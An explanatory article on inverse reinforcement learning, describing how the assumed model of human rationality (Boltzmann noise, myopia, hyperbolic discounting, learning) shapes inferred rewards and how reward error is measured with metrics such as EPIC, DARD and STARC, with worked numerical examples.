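# How much inferred rewards depend on the assumed model of human rationality

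## Why does inferring a reward require a model of human rationality?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. A program takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver chose, and returns a reward, which is a function that scores states or actions and represents the person's goals. Engineers use IRL when they cannot write the goal down themselves. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and dynamic discrete choice, an older, related field in economics. They give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, a task for which nobody has a ready formula. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

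A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. A driver who takes the slow road along the river may like the view, or may never have heard of the bypass, and the record is the same in both cases. To infer a reward from it, the program needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. This assumption is the rationality model (also called the planner, the human model or the behavioural model in some papers), and changing it can change the reward inferred from the same record.

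### From rewards to actions, and back

Most work in the field describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the driver, road junctions), a set of actions in each state (the roads leading out), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

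A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. If the person carries on as well as possible, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterward, averaged over the states the action might lead to.

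Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a good policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring the reward by inverting a rationality model.

The simplest model to invert is perfect rationality, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q, but it works badly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every action is equally good. Perfect rationality also fails on real data. Suppose the program has the driver's reward right, and the driver takes one wrong turn. A perfectly rational driver would never have taken it, so the program has to reject the correct reward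 or change it until the wrong turn is optimal.

The ambiguity is worse when the discount factor and the person's beliefs about transitions are unknown as well as the reward. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a process with 10 states and 2 actions. By their formula, the policy has 10 free parameters, while the reward, discount factor and beliefs that produce it have 211. Even perfect knowledge of the policy cannot determine all 211, so researchers have to fix most of them by assumption. They usually assume that the person knows the true transition probabilities and has a discount factor that the researcher also knows.

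### The Boltzmann model and a worked example

The usual repair for the wrong turn is to let the person make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. This is Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best action. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

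Take the smallest possible case: one state and two options, A and B, each of which ends the task, so that Q is simply the reward. The formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β × (r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. Here that logarithm is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The inferred reward difference is therefore about 1 if we assume β = 1, but about 0.5 if we assume β = 2, because doubling β halves the reward difference needed to produce the same choices.

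Neither answer fits the data better, and more data would not help. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. This ambiguity is fairly mild. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a robot that optimises either version will do the same thing.

### Maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating

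The example is a tiny instance of maximum likelihood: choose the reward under which the recorded actions are most probable. For a reward with parameters θ and a record of n states and actions, the estimate is

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σ_t log π̃(a_t | s_t; θ)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write the tilde on π̃ to mark the policy that the program assumes, and keep π* for the one that the person really follows. A gap between the two is misspecification. The person generated the data with π*, and the program reads them as if they came from π̃.

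Bayesian IRL keeps a whole probability distribution over rewards. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical record holds too little information to single out one reward, and proposed starting from a prior P(R) and updating it on each observed action. With the Boltzmann model as the likelihood, the posterior is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_t [ exp(β Q*(s_t, a_t; R)) / Z_t(R) ]

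Here Q* is the value of acting optimally afterwards, and Z_t(R) is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions available at step t. Suppose the program has only two candidates, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", and starts with equal probability on each. At β = 1, a single choice of A raises the probability of the first candidate to 73%, and three choices of A raise it to 95%. At β = 2, one choice raises it to 88%. Because the candidates have a fixed scale, β no longer cancels out, and it determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence.

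The rationality model enters both formulas at the same point, as the probability of an action given a reward. A researcher can substitute another model, and the algorithm may well return an answer without any sign that anything is wrong.

### Why Boltzmann became the default

One reason to use the Boltzmann model comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what other options are available, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis uses a version in which those odds depend only on the difference in value, d, through some function ψ(d). The odds of A against B, times the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, exp(βd), which give the Boltzmann formula.

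The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the argument's conditions, so the step from "73%" to "a difference of 1" in the example above depends only on the assumed formula.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential differently, and much later IRL work builds on their version. They used GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and described each route by features such as the miles of each type of road and the numbers of left and right turns. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' average features. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. In a road network without chance events, this distribution makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(reward of the route), and fitting it is the same as maximising the likelihood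 of the recorded trips.

This model applies the exponential to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir apply it to single actions, and the predictions differ. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. Under the route model, the driver takes each route with probability one third. Under the action model, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance events correctly, whereas Rawat and Rust note that the original makes the person look risk-seeking when outcomes are random.

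*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann formula as the maximum-entropy description of someone who settles for a good enough expected reward, with a lower β the further that reward falls below the best possible. Economists derive the same formula for a person who makes no mistakes. They assume that each action carries an extra reward that the person sees and the researcher does not. If those hidden rewards follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look Boltzmann-rational to the researcher. The formula can therefore describe either someone who optimises imperfectly or someone who optimises perfectly for rewards that are partly hidden, and the researcher cannot tell which from choice frequencies alone.

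The convergence of so many arguments is impressive, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) counts it as part of how the field settled on the model, but it is weaker as evidence about people. Pitis offers his axioms as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, and he acknowledges where they fail. For example, given ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, the formula puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases because there are more of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, and that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of their limits.

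Still, Boltzmann rationality has an advantage over perfect rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann assumption tolerates many kinds. It also finds that none of the standard models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy) tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these models cover most IRL algorithms in the literature.

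### The rival models

Most of the alternatives change one term of the Bellman equation, which is how Chan and colleagues organise them.

Myopia means giving too little weight to later rewards. A modeller can represent it by lowering γ or by assuming that the person plans only a few steps ahead. Misjudging myopia can reverse the inferred preference, which is worse than changing the reward's scale. Suppose option A gives a reward of 2 at once, option B gives an unknown reward one step later, and the person again picks A 73% of the time, with β = 1. The discounted value of B must then be 1. If γ is assumed to be 0.9, the inferred reward for B is about 1.1, less than A's. If γ is assumed to be 0.25, it is 4, twice A's. If the person's γ really is 0.25, assuming 0.9 ranks the two rewards in the wrong order.

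A person with false internal dynamics has mistaken beliefs about what their actions will cause. They plan sensibly, but with the wrong transition probabilities. For example, someone new to a robot arm might push the joystick the wrong way, and Hong and colleagues say the robot may then infer the wrong goal.

Chan and colleagues model optimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The person therefore overestimates the chance of good outcomes when ω is positive and is pessimistic when it is negative.

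A risk-sensitive person's choices depend on the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Loss aversion is closely related and means that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

Models of human rationality can put the randomness in each choice or in the policy that produces the choices. In ordinary Boltzmann rationality, each choice is drawn independently, so if both sides of an obstacle are equally good, someone who has passed it on the left nine times still has a 50% chance of going right on the tenth. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), the person draws one policy, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it, so nine passes on the left are good evidence that the tenth will be on the left too.

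### Prediction, reward and performance

Studies that compare these models measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts human actions outside the data used to fit it. Ziebart and colleagues measured it on 7,403 withheld taxi trips. The most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.3% for the action-level Boltzmann model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward, so the test could not show whether the inferred reward was correct.

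Reward error is the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward, by a stated measure. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward, which usually means using a simulated person. Rawat and Rust give an example of how much reward error can differ from prediction error. If the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. But this reward mixes what the person wants with what the person expects to happen next, so its predictions can be wrong when the transition probabilities change.

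Downstream performance is how well a system does, by the true reward, when it acts on the inferred reward or on the human model. It can be good even when the inferred reward is wrong. In the two-option example, a program that wrongly assumes β = 2 gets the reward difference wrong by half but still picks the right option. Performance can also be poor when the inferred reward is nearly right, and Hong and colleagues explain why this is hard to rule out. Researchers infer a reward, rather than simply copy the person's actions, so that they can use it in environments where nobody has recorded the person acting. Some of those environments will magnify a small difference between the inferred reward and the true one, so no bound on reward error guarantees good performance in an unknown environment.

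## How can reward error be measured when nobody can observe the true reward?

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, and asking people to state it doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Chan and colleagues imagine a study in which people supply both their behaviour and their reward, and a program tries to predict the reward from the behaviour. People in such a study may exaggerate, or be unable to put a number on what they want, so the experimenter has to assume something about how their wants determine their answers. If that assumption is wrong, the study compares one mistaken inference with another, and the data may not reveal the mistake.

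Researchers get around this with four experimental designs.

### Four experimental designs

The cleanest design uses a simulated person. The experimenter chooses a reward and a bias, computes the resulting policy, and gives the behaviour it produces to the inference program. Chan and colleagues did this in 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states each carried a reward that could take four values, giving 64 possible reward combinations. With so few candidates, they could calculate the Bayesian posterior exactly, so none of the error came from approximation. They could also vary one bias at a time, which is impossible with volunteers because real people have a mixture of biases, some not yet discovered. A simulation can't show whether real people have the bias in question, or how strongly. It also allows the inference program to have a perfectly correct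 human model, which nobody will have for a real person.

Experimenters can instead give real people a task with a known score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a road-crossing game in which players have 30 seconds to reach the other side. They earn points for moving forward and finishing early, and lose points for collisions. The players' behaviour reflects their real biases, and the score can serve as the true reward. However, players may also care about things the score leaves out. Someone who waits longer at the kerb than the score justifies may be planning badly, or may dislike collisions more than the score penalises them. If the inferred reward gives collisions more weight than the score does, the difference may therefore be an inference error or an accurate reflection of what the player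 wants.

Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and replaced the human with a network trained to copy the recorded actions (behaviour cloning). The part of the reward to be inferred was the pad's horizontal position, which the experimenters had set themselves. Because the clone gives a probability for every action in every state, rather than just a sample of actions, they could measure exactly how far an assumed human model was from the simulated human. But the clone is itself a model that pools ten people who may play quite differently, and any copying mistakes count as human biases.

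The last design uses real behaviour and no known reward. The players had a score, but Kim and colleagues inferred the reward from the actions of 52 people in the crossing game and 47 in a highway game. Their rationality model lets the number of steps a person plans ahead vary from state to state. They report that it predicts withheld actions better than a standard method with unlimited planning, that the two methods infer consistent rewards, and that the inferred planning depth correlates with questionnaire measures of anxiety and impulsivity. None of these results measures reward error, because a wrong reward can predict actions well and the questionnaire correlations support the inferred planning depth but provide little evidence about the reward.

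Agreement between methods is better evidence, but only if the methods would fail in different ways. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests grouping reward models that come from different techniques or data, because a larger group is more likely to be correct. This argument is reasonable when a group combines IRL with, say, rewards learned from people's comparisons, but much weaker when the group consists of IRL methods that all assume Boltzmann rationality, since they may all make the same mistake.

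### Five measures of error

Even an experimenter who knows the true reward must decide how to measure the distance to it.

Log loss suits programs that return a probability for each candidate reward. It is −ln P(θ* | data), where θ* is the true reward's parameters, and lower is better. With 64 equally likely rewards, a program that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64 = 4.16. A program that gives the true reward 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.61. The last score is worse than that of the program that has learned nothing, so log loss helps expose confident mistakes. But it doesn't measure how bad the wrong candidates are. A program that gives the true reward 10% scores 2.30 whether the other 90% is on a nearly identical reward or on the exact opposite.

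The remaining measures compare a single inferred reward with the true one:

- Squared parameter distance, which Hong and colleagues use, is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of parameters.
- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of parameters, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
- Correlation is similar, but subtracts each reward's average first, so adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference.
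- Return after re-optimising is the true reward that a policy collects when it is optimal for the inferred reward. The shortfall from the best possible return is called regret.

Suppose a robot can take someone to one of three places, A, B or C, with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. Each trip ends the task, and the robot picks the place with the highest inferred reward. The table gives the results for four possible inferences.

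| Inferred rewards for A, B, C | Squared distance | Cosine similarity | Correlation | Return | Return if A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 14, 12, 10 | 300 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.9, 2, 2.1 | 8.8 | 0.75 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Squared distance is a poor measure of error here. The inference with by far the largest distance (300) is harmless, while one with a distance of 8.8 sends the robot to the worst place. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that multiplying a reward by a large number can move it any distance without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. They object to Hong and colleagues' measure for this reason. The objection seems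 weaker for Hong and colleagues' experiments, where the only unknown parameter was either the position of the pad or the value of one goal relative to another fixed at 1, so the reward could not be freely rescaled. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge the problem and recommend more robust measures for future work.

Return can be misleading, as the third row shows, even though it may seem to be the measure that matters in practice. The inferred reward has B and C in the wrong order, but the robot performs perfectly until A closes, when it goes to the worst place. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to show that re-optimising can make a bad reward look good. It can also make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm produces a poor policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids the method because training even one policy in its environments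 takes a lot of resources.

The measures can disagree within a single experiment. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, the reward inferred from a driver who planned 3 steps ahead had a better cosine similarity than the reward inferred from one who planned 5 (0.999 against 0.940), but a worse normalised return (0.939 against 0.981).

The return also depends on which policy the experimenter tests. Gleave and colleagues tried adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together, on a task that required steering around a wall to reach a goal. The policies trained alongside the rewards had returns of about −5, roughly as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same inferred rewards had returns between −27 and −31. The inferred rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes the original policies took but poor elsewhere.

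### Harmless differences and harmful ones

Rescaling and adding a constant are not the only changes that leave the best policy alone. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent moves from a start to a midpoint to a goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The true reward is 0 for the first move and 10 for the second. Shaping gives the midpoint a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0. The first move then earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0, and the second earns 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 10. But the discounted total is still 9, since 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. The bonus of 4.5 for reaching the midpoint cancels the penalty of 5 for leaving it, which is also worth 4.5 after discounting, so shaping doesn't change any decision.

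Skalse and Abate note that a Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically under a reward and its shaped version, so it would be unfair to count shaping as an error of inference. But whether the shaping cancels out depends on γ. For someone with γ = 0.5, the walk is worth 5 under the original reward and 7 under the shaped one. If offered 6 immediately instead of the walk, this person would accept under the original reward and refuse under the shaped one.

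A difference confined to a few states, however, can produce a much worse policy. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reaches that state, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to reach it. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. An error that hardly shows in recorded behaviour may therefore dominate a robot's behaviour once it starts optimising the reward.

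### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore scale, constants and shaping. Its calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. Changing a state's potential changes both the reward for the move and these averages, and the changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, 0.5 gives 0.5, and −1 gives 1.

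In one test, two rewards on a small grid had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded. One of the rewards included a cliff, and if the walker could slip, the best route under that reward moved away from the edge. Re-optimising on the non-slippery grid would have shown no difference between the rewards, but their EPIC distance was 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that regret is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, even in an environment with different transition probabilities. This partly answers Hong and colleagues' worry that some unknown environment could magnify any small error. But the constant grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to moves that the optimal policies make. Coverage made a large difference for Mirage, whose distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when the moves came from an expert and 0.397 when they came from a mixture of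 expert and random behaviour.

EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards because its averages include impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A network that was never trained on such a move may give it any value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD draws next states from a model of the environment so that nearly all the moves are realistic. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, DARD is suited to environments whose transition probabilities will stay much the same.

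*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of metrics called Standardised Reward Comparison. These also ignore differences that average out over chance events, such as the difference between a reward of 2 for certain and a reward of 4 or 0 on a coin toss. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so this regret is low if and only if the distance is small. These guarantees apply to an environment with specified transition probabilities and a specified discount factor. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

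STARC values can be hard to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and its shaped version, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they were useful only for ranking. Skalse and Abate use a version that runs from 0 to 1 and describe 0.5 as "nearly orthogonal", but by their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 between the standardised rewards, and orthogonal rewards would be 0.71 apart.

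A distance that covers every policy may also be stricter than an application needs, because it counts errors in ranking bad policies that no robot would choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures from weak ones, which require only that the best action match, to strong ones, which require the whole reward to match. A weak measure is enough for a robot that will repeat one task in one place, but not for most uses of IRL.

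EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare an inferred reward with a reference reward, so they still need a true one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses a person's ranking of outcomes instead. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 1 if the reward ranks the outcomes as the person does and −1 if it reverses their ranking. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 4, which is better than staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked than take the gamble, but agrees with the rest of the ranking, the reward matches their preference on five of the six pairs of options, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

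In a study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient raised the rate of choosing rewards that trained good policies by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adapts it for training reward models directly. Ranking outcomes is probably easier than putting numbers on them, but Chan and colleagues' objection to stated rewards still applies. A person who underestimates the danger of a 10% chance of crashing will rank that gamble too high, and a reward that reproduces this mistaken ranking will get a perfect score.

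## What happens when a biased person is treated as merely noisy?

As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, a Boltzmann-rational person needs a perfect estimate of how good every action is, yet sometimes picks a worse one. These mistakes are random, whereas a biased person errs in the same direction each time. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead will pass up the same distant reward every day, however large it is. A program that models all mistakes as random will treat this consistency as evidence that the person doesn't want the reward.

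*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues studied hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals.

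In the study, someone walks to lunch through a small grid of streets. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to them and a donut store is worth 6, and the short way to the café passes the store. At the start, the store is 3 steps away and the café is 5, so with k = 1 the café's discounted value is 10/6 = 1.67 and the store's is 6/4 = 1.5. The person sets off for the café. At the store's door, however, the store's value is 6 and the café, still two steps away, has a value of only 3.3, so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call this person naive for not foreseeing the change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

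Their program allows for naive, sophisticated and consistent people, several noise levels, and false beliefs about which places are open. It infers all of these together with the person's preferences. From a record of three lunches, two at the donut store and one at the café by the long route, it inferred a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. A program that assumed the person was time-consistent inferred a preference for donuts from the same record and treated the café visit as noise.

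There was no true reward to check these answers against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with human judgements. Of 50 people, 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café, which is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen two trips to the café rated temptation the best explanation for a detour into the store. Without that background, people more often explained such a detour by ignorance of a closer donut store or a liking for this one. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation.

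These experiments show that the inferred preference can reverse when the rationality model changes, and that people find the biased explanation natural. They can't show that the explanation is correct. The paper lists alternatives to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Eight changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues took up the question in 2021 with simulated people, whose true rewards they had set themselves. Their starting point was the update that a rational planner repeats until the values settle:

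V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) (r + γV(s′))

V(s) is the value of state s, and the other symbols are as in the Bellman equation. Each bias changes one part of the update, and a single number sets the bias's strength.

| Bias | Change to the update | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum over actions becomes an average weighted by exp(β × value) | Allows for their own random mistakes when planning, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula |
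| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1 | With n above 1, treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | P is proportional to its old value × exp(ω × (r + γV)) | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes if ω is positive, and of bad ones if it is negative |
| Loss aversion | r becomes log(1 + gain), or −c × log(1 + loss) | Weighs losses more heavily than gains if c is above 1 |
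| Peak reward | r + γV becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | With α near 1, cares only about the best moment |
| Myopic discounting | γ is lower than its true value | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Short horizon | The update runs only h times | Ignores rewards more than h steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV becomes (r + V) / (1 + kV) | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

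This scheme lets the program run the same Bayesian inference for every bias, changing only the policy it computes for each candidate reward. But the equations simplify the psychology, and the hyperbolic one leaves out the behaviour that interested Evans and colleagues, going back on a plan. Under Chan and colleagues' update, a reward of R at a distance of d steps has a value of R / (1 + dkR), whose reciprocal is 1/R + dk. Adding the same delay to two rewards adds the same amount to both reciprocals, so it can't reverse their order. The modelled person is therefore impatient but, in a simple choice between two delayed rewards, sticks to the original plan.

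### A worked example of a confident mistake

In one of Chan and colleagues' illustrations, a person on a grid has a small reward nearby and a possibly larger one further away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so only the nearby reward affects their choice. A Boltzmann-rational person would be likely to choose the nearby reward only if it was not much smaller than the distant one.

A simpler version of the same situation has two options. A near reward is 2 steps away and worth 1. A far reward is 6 steps away and worth either 0.5 or 4, and the program starts by assigning each value a probability of one half. The person plans 3 steps ahead and takes the near reward.

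With γ = 0.99, a Boltzmann program values the near option at 0.99² × 1 = 0.98. It values the far option at 0.99⁶ × 4 = 3.77 if the reward there is 4, and at 0.47 if the reward is 0.5. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the near option is then

- 1 / (1 + exp(3.77 − 0.98)) = 5.8% if the far reward is 4,
- 1 / (1 + exp(0.47 − 0.98)) = 62% if the far reward is 0.5.

By Bayes' rule, belief in 4 falls from 50% to 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.62), or about 9%. If 4 is correct, the log loss rises from 0.69 to 2.46. A program with the correct model leaves its belief at 50%, because this person would have taken the near reward in either case.

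The Boltzmann program scores better when the far reward is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.09, but only by luck, because it reaches the same conclusion whatever the true reward is. Its average log loss over the two equally likely cases is 1.28, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored without observing anything.

More observations make the error worse, because the person will take the near reward every time and the program counts each repetition as fresh evidence. After three choices, it assigns a probability of about 0.08% to the far reward being 4. A higher β has a similar effect because it makes each choice stronger evidence. At β = 10, a single choice gives a log loss of about 28 if the far reward is 4.

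This error can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a robot can reach either reward and picks the one with the higher expected value. Before observing the person, it expects (4 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.25 from the far option and goes there. After the Boltzmann inference at β = 1, it expects only about 0.8 from the far option, so it takes the near reward of 1 instead. Observing the person and misreading them therefore lowers the robot's average reward over the two cases from 2.25 to 1.

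### Worse than no inference at all

Chan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in larger simulations. In their random decision processes, each action could lead to either of two states, and the program observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. They compared a program that knew the type and strength of the person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The Boltzmann program's log loss could be worse than the prior's, which means the program would have had a better estimate of the reward if it had never observed the person.

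The loss of accuracy from using the Boltzmann model was also much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases that were modeled correctly. Whether the program accounted for a person's bias therefore mattered more than which bias the person had. The Boltzmann assumption also did great harm in a simulation of a driver merging into another lane.

The comparison somewhat favors the program with a perfect model, since the other used a fixed β that nobody had fitted to the person. In the two-option example, β = 0.1 would have lowered belief in 4 only to 46%, so the damage came partly from overconfidence about how reliably the person chooses. But β = 10 was the noise level at which a truly Boltzmann-rational person revealed most about their reward in these simulations, so it was not an artificially bad setting.

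In a companion study, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found a similar failure when the person's behaviour changes with experience. They simulated a person learning to cross a slippery 5 × 5 grid, with 25 possible rewards. The person started knowing nothing about the value of each move and revised their estimates after each attempt. After 181 attempts, a program that assumed a fixed Boltzmann policy gave the true reward an average probability only marginally above 4%, the figure for a random guess. A program that assumed the person was learning did about as badly when the person's policy was fixed. Log loss penalises confident errors more heavily than average probability does, so an average near 4% means a log loss at least about as bad as the prior's.

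Giles and Chan found that inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour came to match the program's assumptions. They take this as support for letting volunteers practise before recording them, as is commonly done. Practice would not help against a bias that persists, such as a short planning horizon.

### How accurate the replacement must be

These results are useful in practice because a program often doesn't need to know the exact strength of a bias. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength led to much better inference than the Boltzmann model. Inference was still significantly better than under the Boltzmann model when the program assumed a different bias of the same general kind, such as steep discounting when the person actually had a short horizon, or the reverse.

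The two-option example shows why. A program that wrongly assumes a horizon of 5 steps instead of 3 still correctly treats the far reward, 6 steps away, as irrelevant to the choice. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice with γ = 0.5 assumes the wrong kind of myopia, but it discounts a far reward of 4 to only 0.06 and a far reward of 0.5 to 0.01. Both values lead to almost the same prediction about the choice, so the probability it assigns to a far reward of 4 stays at 49%.

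This tolerance does not cover every error in the assumed strength of the bias. If the program assumes a horizon of 7 steps and no noise, it infers that the person considered the far reward and turned it down, and it rules out 4 altogether. A moderate overestimate of the horizon is harmless unless it includes a reward that the person never considered. Underestimating the horizon can make the program ignore evidence about distant rewards that the person did consider.

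Giles and Chan report a similar result for learning. In most cases, a program that expected the person to learn performed well even when it had the details of the learning process wrong.

### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a program could learn more from some biased people than from a perfectly rational person, if it modelled the bias correctly. They had expected the perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

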